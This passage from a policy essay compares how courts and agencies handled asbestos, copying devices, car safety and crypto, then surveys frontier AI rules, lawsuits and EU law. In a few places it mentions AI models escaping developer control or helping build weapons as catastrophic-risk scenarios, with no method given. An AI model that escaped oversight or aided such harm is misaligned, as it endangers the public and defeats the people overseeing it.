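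The suits still uncovered evidence and helped reduce asbestos use. In 1977 lawyers obtained letters that no regulator had found, by Sumner Simpson, who had run the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan. He had written in 1935 that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". American use of asbestos peaked in 1973 and had fallen by more than 90 per cent by the early 1990s. Federal workplace limits, which began in 1971, and bad publicity also contributed to the decline.

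Federal regulation of asbestos also went badly. In 1989, after ten years of study, the Environmental Protection Agency banned almost all uses of asbestos. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had decided *Borel*, struck down most of the ban because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported. On compensation, the Supreme Court wrote in 1999 that the litigation "calls for national legislation". At least 15 reform bills had failed in Congress by 2005, and a pending bill to create a national trust fund failed in the Senate in 2006.

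### Home taping and file sharing

Copyright judges had an easier job because they only had to decide whether a company that sells a copying tool is liable for what its customers copy. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in 1975. Universal and Disney sued in 1976, arguing that Sony was liable when viewers taped films off the air. A trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979, but an appeals court ruled for the studios in 1981.

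In January 1984, the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony v. Universal*. The majority held that taping a programme to watch it later is fair use, and that the seller of a copying device is not liable if the device is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". An engineer could apply that test before building anything. Millions of homes already had a recorder, so a ruling for the studios would have been very awkward to enforce. The studios went on to earn a fortune from video cassettes, so losing the case turned out to benefit them.

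Napster opened in 1999. Its users kept songs on their own computers, and Napster ran a central index of who had which song. Record companies sued within months. The Ninth Circuit ruled in February 2001 that *Sony* did not protect Napster, which knew of particular infringing files and could have blocked them. Napster shut down that July.

Other companies designed their software around the ruling. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that needed no central index, so they could not see or block particular songs. Two courts applied *Sony* and ruled for them, in 2003 and 2004. In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *MGM v. Grokster* that a company that distributes a tool with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the tool also has lawful uses. The companies' own documents showed that they had tried to attract Napster's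 former users, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted songs. Grokster closed within five months, but a similar service, LimeWire, lasted until a judge shut it down in 2010.

Between 2003 and 2008 the record companies sued or threatened about 35,000 individuals, many of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. The industry's US revenue fell by about half in the decade after 1999, partly because of piracy. Licensed services such as iTunes, and later streaming, did more than any court judgment to bring paying customers back.

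The Supreme Court's rules from *Sony* and *Grokster* have lasted well, but Congress filled in some details that judges could not have supplied. A 1992 law put a royalty on digital audio recorders, and a 1998 law protects websites that remove infringing material when a copyright owner complains. The 1998 law matters more to a video site's daily work than either case does.

### Car safety: did judges push the regulator from rules to recalls?

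In 1966 Congress set up the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mainly to write standards for all new cars rather than regulate case by case. The agency could set standards that manufacturers did not yet know how to meet. It could also make companies recall defective cars, but Congress treated this power almost as an afterthought. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing major new standards, and recalls were its main activity.

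The best-known explanation, given by the law scholar Jerry Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), blames the agency's legal environment rather than the car industry's lobbying. Their 2017 paper, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, reports that the agency lost six of the ten cases over its rules in its first decade of litigation. Manufacturers could sue before they had to comply. Judges also wanted real-world evidence that a technology would work, which the agency could hardly have for a technology it was trying to bring into existence.

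The agency's most damaging court loss came in 1972, over a rule requiring cars to have protection, such as airbags, that worked without any action by passengers. The Sixth Circuit accepted most of the rule but sent it back because the agency had not described its crash-test dummies precisely enough. The ruling left in place an alternative, a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Manufacturers fitted it to 1974 models, and drivers hated it. In October 1974 Congress banned the device, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Safety advocates had estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year.

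Judges were much more willing to uphold recalls. The agency had to show only that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times. It did not need to prove what caused the failures or that anyone had been hurt. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

Recalls were a poor substitute for standards. They only fix defects, and a 2008 study found that vehicle failure accounted for only 2.4 per cent of accidents, while a standard can also protect people in a crash that the driver caused. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective* notes that a recall usually comes after someone has been hurt. Recalls also can't raise safety across a whole industry. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit refused to order a recall of General Motors cars whose rear wheels were said to lock too early, partly because they did no worse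 than comparable cars. Improving all of them was a task for a general rule. By the same reasoning, if every sleep headband on the market delivered three milliamps, an agency could not recall one brand on that ground.

Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, told a Senate subcommittee that this history is mostly wrong. The agency issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972, which suggests that its 1972 defeats had not paralysed it. It needed about nine months to reissue its rule with better dummies. Proposed rules fell sharply only after Congress banned the seat-belt device. The agency's budget was also shrinking, and a new regulator naturally writes most of its rules at the start. The courts were also less hostile over the longer run. The agency won 61 per cent of 23 cases, and on his figures only about one rule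 in 50 ever led to a court decision.

Mashaw and Harfst answer that these counts don't show what the later rules did. Manufacturers seldom sued, because the agency was mostly ordering them to install equipment they already used or planned to use. Seven standards, all from the early 1970s or before, account for 97.5 per cent of the lives that NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002.

Coglianese's dates are hard to reconcile with the claim that judges did most of the damage. The reply still supports a weaker claim, that the agency stopped forcing new technology on manufacturers partly because it feared litigation. Mashaw and Harfst now blame Congress, the White House and the courts. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) takes a more favorable view of the result, presenting the American system as an example of agile governance that can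 support both safety and innovation.

The fight over airbags lasted decades. In 1983 the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from simply repealing the automatic-protection rule, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars. That requirement took full effect with the 1998 models, 26 years after the ruling about the crash-test dummies.

### Crypto-assets: the closest parallel to Kalshi

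The SEC, the securities regulator, chose to bring cases against crypto companies although it was free to write rules. It relied mainly on the test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about shares in orange groves. Under that test, a scheme is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In 2017 the SEC warned that digital tokens could meet this test, in which case the seller must register the offering and publish detailed information about it.

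Crypto companies complained that rules written for shares did not fit a token that might have no company behind it, and that they learned what was illegal only when the SEC sued somebody. The agency, led from 2021 by the former CFTC chairman Gary Gensler, answered that the law was clear enough. By the summer of 2023, when the law firm Patterson Belknap published its analysis *SEC v. Ripple Labs*, the SEC had brought 24 crypto cases that year. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, had asked the SEC for rules in 2022. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 the Third Circuit ordered it to explain the refusal properly.

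The SEC's biggest test case was against Ripple Labs, which it sued in December 2020 over sales of a token called XRP. In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled that Ripple had sold unregistered securities when it raised $728 million from institutions, but that its sales on public exchanges did not involve securities, as ArentFox Schiff's *SDNY’s Ripple Decision Could Have a Rippling Effect on SEC Enforcement Actions* explains. She reasoned that buyers on an exchange could not know whether their money went to Ripple or to another trader, so they could not be relying on Ripple's efforts as the institutions were.

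The distinction follows from the test, but it gives professional investors more protection than the general public. Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same court, rejected the distinction less than three weeks later. Torres fined Ripple $125 million in 2024. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, nearly five years after the case began, and no appeals court had settled the disagreement.

Grayscale's case resembles Kalshi's more closely, because Grayscale also sued its regulator to get a product onto the market. It wanted to list a fund that held bitcoin, so that people could buy shares in the fund through an ordinary brokerage account. The SEC had refused every such fund since the first application in 2013, according to Baker McKenzie's *DC Circuit Hands Victory to Grayscale and Future of Spot Bitcoin ETFs* (2023). But it had approved funds that held bitcoin futures, whose prices closely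 follow bitcoin's. On 29 August 2023 three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously held that treating such similar products differently was arbitrary, and they cancelled the SEC's refusal of Grayscale's fund.

The Grayscale ruling did not order the SEC to approve any bitcoin funds. Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) notes that the ruling also left in place the test the agency had used to reject them, so the SEC could have looked for a better reason. Instead, it approved 11 bitcoin funds in January 2024. As with Kalshi's election contracts, the judges removed an obstacle but wrote no rules for the product.

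Politics then changed the agency's position. Under President Trump, the SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase and Binance, another exchange, in 2025. Congress passed a law that year on stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. A much broader bill, the Clarity Act, would have set the first general framework for the industry, but it failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026 by a vote of 49 to 50, with 60 needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026).

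The SEC had started writing its own rules four weeks earlier. Its proposal contains two exemptions from registration and a safe harbour from classification as a security (Randall, 2026, *Atkins*). Some projects could eventually stop having any duties under securities law (Law360, *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions*). The proposal would also preempt state authority (Alois, 2026, *Regulation Crypto Assets*), much as the CFTC's swap proposal would for sports contracts. In September the SEC went further and let certain crypto projects support trading in tokenised shares for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers.

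The two exemptions are probably the safest part, because in 1996 Congress expressly allowed the SEC to exempt offerings from the registration law. The safe harbour looks more vulnerable to legal challenge. If it amounts to an interpretation of the word "security", judges no longer have to defer to it. A later commission could also repeal the whole package, which it could not have done to the Clarity Act.

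### Comparing the four

These four cases can't prove a general law, especially because they are famous for long or dramatic litigation. A list of technologies handled through a few quiet lawsuits or one sensible regulation would look very different. The four cases also differ in much more than the route governments took.

| History | Time to a stable rule | Who paid | What information came out | Who finished the work |
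|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Liability rule in 1973, ban on the last imported form in 2024 | Companies and insurers, over $70 billion by 2002; workers who fell ill after the money had gone | What companies knew in the 1930s | An agency, for the ban; nobody, for compensation |
| Home copying and file sharing | About seven years from the first suit for recorders, six from Napster's launch for file sharing | Record companies, failed start-ups and thousands of users | How the start-ups sought infringing customers | Mostly the courts, with two statutes |
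| Car safety | 26 years from the 1972 ruling to airbags in every new car | Motorists, and carmakers through recalls | Defect reports that the law requires from manufacturers | Congress, for airbags |
| Crypto-assets | None yet, nine years after the SEC's first warning | Companies, in penalties and legal fees; investors in failed tokens | Disagreement inside the SEC over which tokens were securities | Congress, for stablecoins; the SEC is still writing the rest |

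Courts came closest to settling the rules for a technology in the copying cases. The dispute was about money, a few companies made the tools, and courts could state the rule in one sentence that designers could follow. Asbestos needed a payment schedule for hundreds of thousands of people, and crypto needs disclosure forms suited to tokens. Judges seldom write either well. Even the copying rules came after the public had adopted the product, as did the first rulings on AI training.

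Lawsuits were an effective way to uncover what people, including regulators, had tried to hide. The SEC's messages about tokens became public because Ripple demanded the agency's internal emails. But litigation produced such evidence years late and only about the parties, whereas NHTSA receives regular reports of deaths, injuries and complaints from all the major vehicle manufacturers because Congress required them in 2000.

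Agencies have hardly been faster than courts. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years on an asbestos ban, and a court struck down most of it two years later. The SEC could have written crypto rules at any point after 2017. In three of the four histories, an agency had some power to act early but lost in court, lost its political support or decided not to use the power. Lawsuits then took the place of rules until Congress or the agency tried again.

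## Who can write binding rules for frontier AI, and who is suing to stop them?

The federal government has tried once to write binding rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. A change of president ended the attempt before any court could rule on it.

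### The reporting rule that never became final

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower, and owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

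The order required a company to describe its training runs, explain how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do harm. It did not require good results, so a company could report that its model gave useful advice on nerve agents and release it the next day.

The department surveyed companies in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report every three months on the training they planned for the next six months, and the department expected it to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never issued a final rule.

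The rule might well have survived a lawsuit. Section 705 of the Act lets the President demand information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, and even after *Loper Bright* a word like "appropriate" gives an agency some discretion. The challengers' best argument would have been that Congress meant to authorize surveys of industries that supply the military, not ongoing reporting by companies that sell chatbots.

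### What agencies can use now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, knows more about testing frontier models than any other federal body. Developers let it test their models, but it cannot compel them to.

Other agencies have powers over AI but were set up for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can pursue a developer that lies about its safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration can review a model inside a medical device, and the car safety regulator can order a recall if a model steers a car unsafely. The Commerce Department, which controls exports, issued a rule in January 2025 requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.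 The defence department can set conditions for what it buys.

No statute gives any of these agencies the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

### Could an agency order safety tests before release?

Suppose a future administration wants to bar the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until an approved laboratory has tested whether it helps people build biological weapons or attack computer systems. The agency issuing the rule would have to find the authority for it in an existing statute.

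| Existing power | What it could support | Where a challenge would strike |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training and on tests the company has already run | Collecting information does not include forbidding a release |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Cases against developers that mislead customers about safety | The law protects consumers, and the victims of a weapon may never have used the model |
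| Consumer Product Safety Act | Standards for household goods | The law covers "articles", and judges have usually treated software as a service |
| Export controls | Tests as a condition of sending weights abroad | A release inside the United States may involve no export |
| Government purchasing | Tests for models that agencies buy | A developer can decline to sell to the government |

The Defense Production Act looks like the most promising candidate, but only for part of the rule. The Act also lets the President put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. That would get the military a model sooner, but it would not stop the public from getting an unsafe one.

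Export controls are harder to challenge in court than the other options because Congress exempted most such decisions from review under the APA. A developer might agree to testing to get a licence to put its model weights on servers in Europe or Asia. But the 2025 rule did not apply to models whose weights anyone may download, and a company could still offer an untested model to Americans from a domestic data centre.

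If the agency stretched one of these statutes to cover the whole rule, it would face the major questions doctrine, and courts would weigh Congress's failure to pass similar bills against it, as the Supreme Court did in *West Virginia v. EPA*. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model. Congress has not passed the bill, and a developer's lawyers would surely cite that.

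Even if an agency clearly had the authority to issue a rule, a court could still strike it down because the agency's reasons were inadequate. The agency would have to explain why it chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations when developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing. It would also have to show that its tests measure what matters. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI are much newer than crash-test dummies were in 1972, when the car safety agency lost a court case over them.

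The First Amendment is a further risk to binding rules for frontier AI. Judges dislike any requirement to get government approval before publishing, and they have not decided whether a model or its output counts as speech.

Judges defer more to the government when it invokes national security, as a 2026 ruling against Anthropic shows, and the agency would have good reason to invoke it for a rule about biological weapons. Even so, existing law probably supports mandatory reporting and little more. Compulsory testing before release would need a new statute, which would resolve the objections about authority but not the one about free speech.

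### What California and New York require

State legislatures can write new rules without relying on old federal statutes. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Those companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

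When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on it, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

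SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. A developer can set a lax threshold for biological risk and comply by publishing that threshold and keeping to it. Kalshi was in a similar position after Judge Cobb's ruling. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

The first public dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI denied the accusation. As of early December 2026, the attorney general appears to have brought no public case under the law.

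New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. She and the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law. It differs mainly in giving developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill legislators originally passed.

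These penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and 0.005 per cent for one that takes in $20 billion. The laws probably influence companies less through fines than through publicity and the risk that someone who later sues will use their published promises as evidence.

### Washington against the states

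Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. The Justice Department's memo creating it describes these lawsuits as its "sole responsibility", and BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* dates the task force's launch to 9 January 2026. Trump's order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42 billion broadband programme from states with such laws.

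An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one. For frontier AI, the Justice Department has no statute comparable to the one it relies on in the sports betting cases.

The order tried to get around this by asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws. But the commission could not defend even its net neutrality rules under its 1996 law, and it would be harder to defend a claim that the same law covers AI models. The doctrines that would block an ambitious federal safety rule would also block an ambitious federal rule overriding state safety laws.

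That leaves Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of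 advanced AI.

A Senate draft went further in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, its negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. The hypothetical testing rule lacks that power. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers that month. Neither of these drafts has become law.

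The bargaining will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. Trump could veto a bill he considers too strict, so a deal would still need something like the June trade of audits for preemption.

Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that the new chief judge of the federal trial court in northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this".

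### The suits against state laws

xAI has brought most of the developers' cases. Its most important target was a Colorado law from 2024 against "algorithmic discrimination", which covered AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026. About two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

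The department had no federal AI statute to rely on, so it made a constitutional argument. The Colorado law exempted systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the government argued that this exemption allowed people to be treated differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires. The argument would not help against SB 53, which has no such exemption and does not concern discrimination.

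No judge ruled on it. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided a request for an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 14 May the state repealed the law and passed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October, while the suit over the old law continued and enforcement remained suspended (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). In July the Trump administration was still citing the repealed law in a new proposal against state AI rules (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

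Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the 2024 law and had already postponed it once, so the suit was not the only reason for the repeal. But the challengers got much of what they wanted without winning a ruling.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, whose ban on tools that make fake nudes carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect and nearly three months after the governor had signed it. The judge refused an emergency order because the delay suggested that no harm was imminent. On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly for the same reason, despite the Justice Department's support for xAI, and found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. The ruling did not address whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI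 appealed the same day.

California has had mixed results defending its AI laws in court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, finding that xAI was unlikely to succeed in its challenge. In August 2025 another judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because Section 230 overrode it and the other on free speech grounds. The companies' best constitutional arguments so far have been against laws that restrict what people may publish.

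Neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. The most likely claims in such a suit are that a state is regulating interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, and that it is forcing companies to speak. On the first claim, the Supreme Court in 2023 let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. On the second claim, the Ninth Circuit in 2024 blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and disinformation. A report on whether a model can help make a weapon is more factual and less political, so a court would probably be more willing to let a state require one.

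### Anthropic against the defence department

Anthropic's dispute with the government was over the company's own restrictions on the use of its Claude models. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the defence department, had used the models since 2024 and in 2025 gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

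On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Biden had used that law for a different purpose, to learn about the dangers of AI models.

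Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed within days and rested on two statutes. Congress requires challenges under one of them to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

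The designation itself failed under the wording of the statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at open disagreement over a contract. The evidence also did not suggest that officials feared sabotage. Anthropic could not access its models once the department had installed them, and a day after the designation became final, a senior official emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

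The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict.

The second statute has a broader definition, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, even without bad intent, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The judges also thought national security assessments called for more deference.

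Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Her reading seems better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and Judge Cobb similarly used the surrounding list to interpret "involve" in Kalshi's case. On the majority's reading, a supplier that openly limits the use of its software might count as a security risk whenever the department finds the limits unreasonable. Still, the majority was right that a commander has reason to worry about a tool whose maker decides what it may do, whatever the maker's motives.

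The two rulings interpret different statutes, so they do not strictly conflict. The department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the second statute, while Lin's judgment blocks the wider bans. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

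Like Kalshi, Anthropic argued that officials had stretched a statutory word too far. Kalshi's victory opened a new market to everyone, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from retaliation. The ruling doesn't make Anthropic's restrictions binding on anyone, so a competitor can accept "all lawful uses", and the department told Anthropic that others would. Kalshi's case also depended almost entirely on the meaning of a statute, while Lin had to decide whether the officials' stated reasons were their real ones.

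### Rules in advance: the European Union

The European Union wrote its rules before anyone sued. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance across the EU.

Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The provider does the testing itself and needs no approval before release, so even the EU has not adopted the hypothetical rule.

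| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
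| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ultimately order the provider to withdraw it from the market. The legislators expressly allowed the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology advances, a clear delegation of the kind American agencies lack for AI.

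A code of practice, which gives providers a recognised way to comply with the Act, was due in May 2025 but did not come out until July, three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it.

Industry pressure has since delayed other parts of the timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, and in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to move most of them from August 2026 to December 2027. They did not change the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

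As of early December 2026, the Commission has therefore had its full powers for only four months and appears to have fined nobody under them. Its best-known action against an AI developer began in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into sexualised images from xAI's chatbot Grok. It used the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, because its enforcement powers under the AI Act had not yet taken effect. A company the Commission fines can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

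## Can lawsuits control the gravest risks of frontier AI?

A frontier developer can lose a lawsuit without breaking any safety law. Negligence law protects everyone whom a company foreseeably puts at risk, so an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, concluded that frontier developers already face considerable liability. But the worst disasters people fear, such as an engineered epidemic or a model that escapes its developer's control, have not happened yet. Lawsuits can prevent them only if the threat of being sued makes companies careful beforehand.

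### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell compared making companies pay after an accident with setting safety rules in advance, and worked out when the prospect of paying is enough (Shavell, 1983). A law journal published the paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, in 1984.

He identified four considerations. Liability works better if the company understands the danger better than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. It works worse if the company could not pay for all the harm or might escape a suit. The fourth consideration, administrative cost, favors liability because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check every company, including the careful ones.

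Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, so a $5 million safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying. A developer that was sure to pay for all the harm would buy it. But an attacker might hide which model he used. If that leaves only a 40 per cent chance of a court holding the developer liable, the developer expects to pay $4 million and skips the safeguard.

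A developer that is certain to lose in court but has only $300 million in assets will also skip the safeguard. It cannot lose more than it has, so a 1 per cent risk of losing everything is an expected loss of $3 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If it also had a 60 per cent chance of escaping liability, its expected loss would be only $1.2 million.

A rule that requires the safeguard solves both problems if the regulator chooses the right safeguard. If the regulator instead requires one that costs $15 million to remove the same risk, society spends that much to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, which is $5 million worse than having no rule and no safeguard.

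Shavell thought practice broadly fitted his analysis. Liability mostly governs everyday accidents, and regulation is heaviest for hazards to health and the environment.

### Frontier developers against the four conditions

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even independent testing groups often hire from the leading companies and depend on them for access to models. The technology also changes quickly. On one widely used coding test, he reports, models went from 60 per cent of the human baseline to nearly 100 per cent in a year, and a federal agency typically needs longer than that to finish a rule.

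However, a developer can know more than the regulator and still not know enough. Our headband company could count burns per thousand users, but no developer has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of one.

AI developers' ability to pay has improved a great deal. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, took $20 billion as the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves, but startups looked less able to, since Anthropic then had revenue of about $2 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It could pay for a $1 billion disaster with less than 1 per cent of that.

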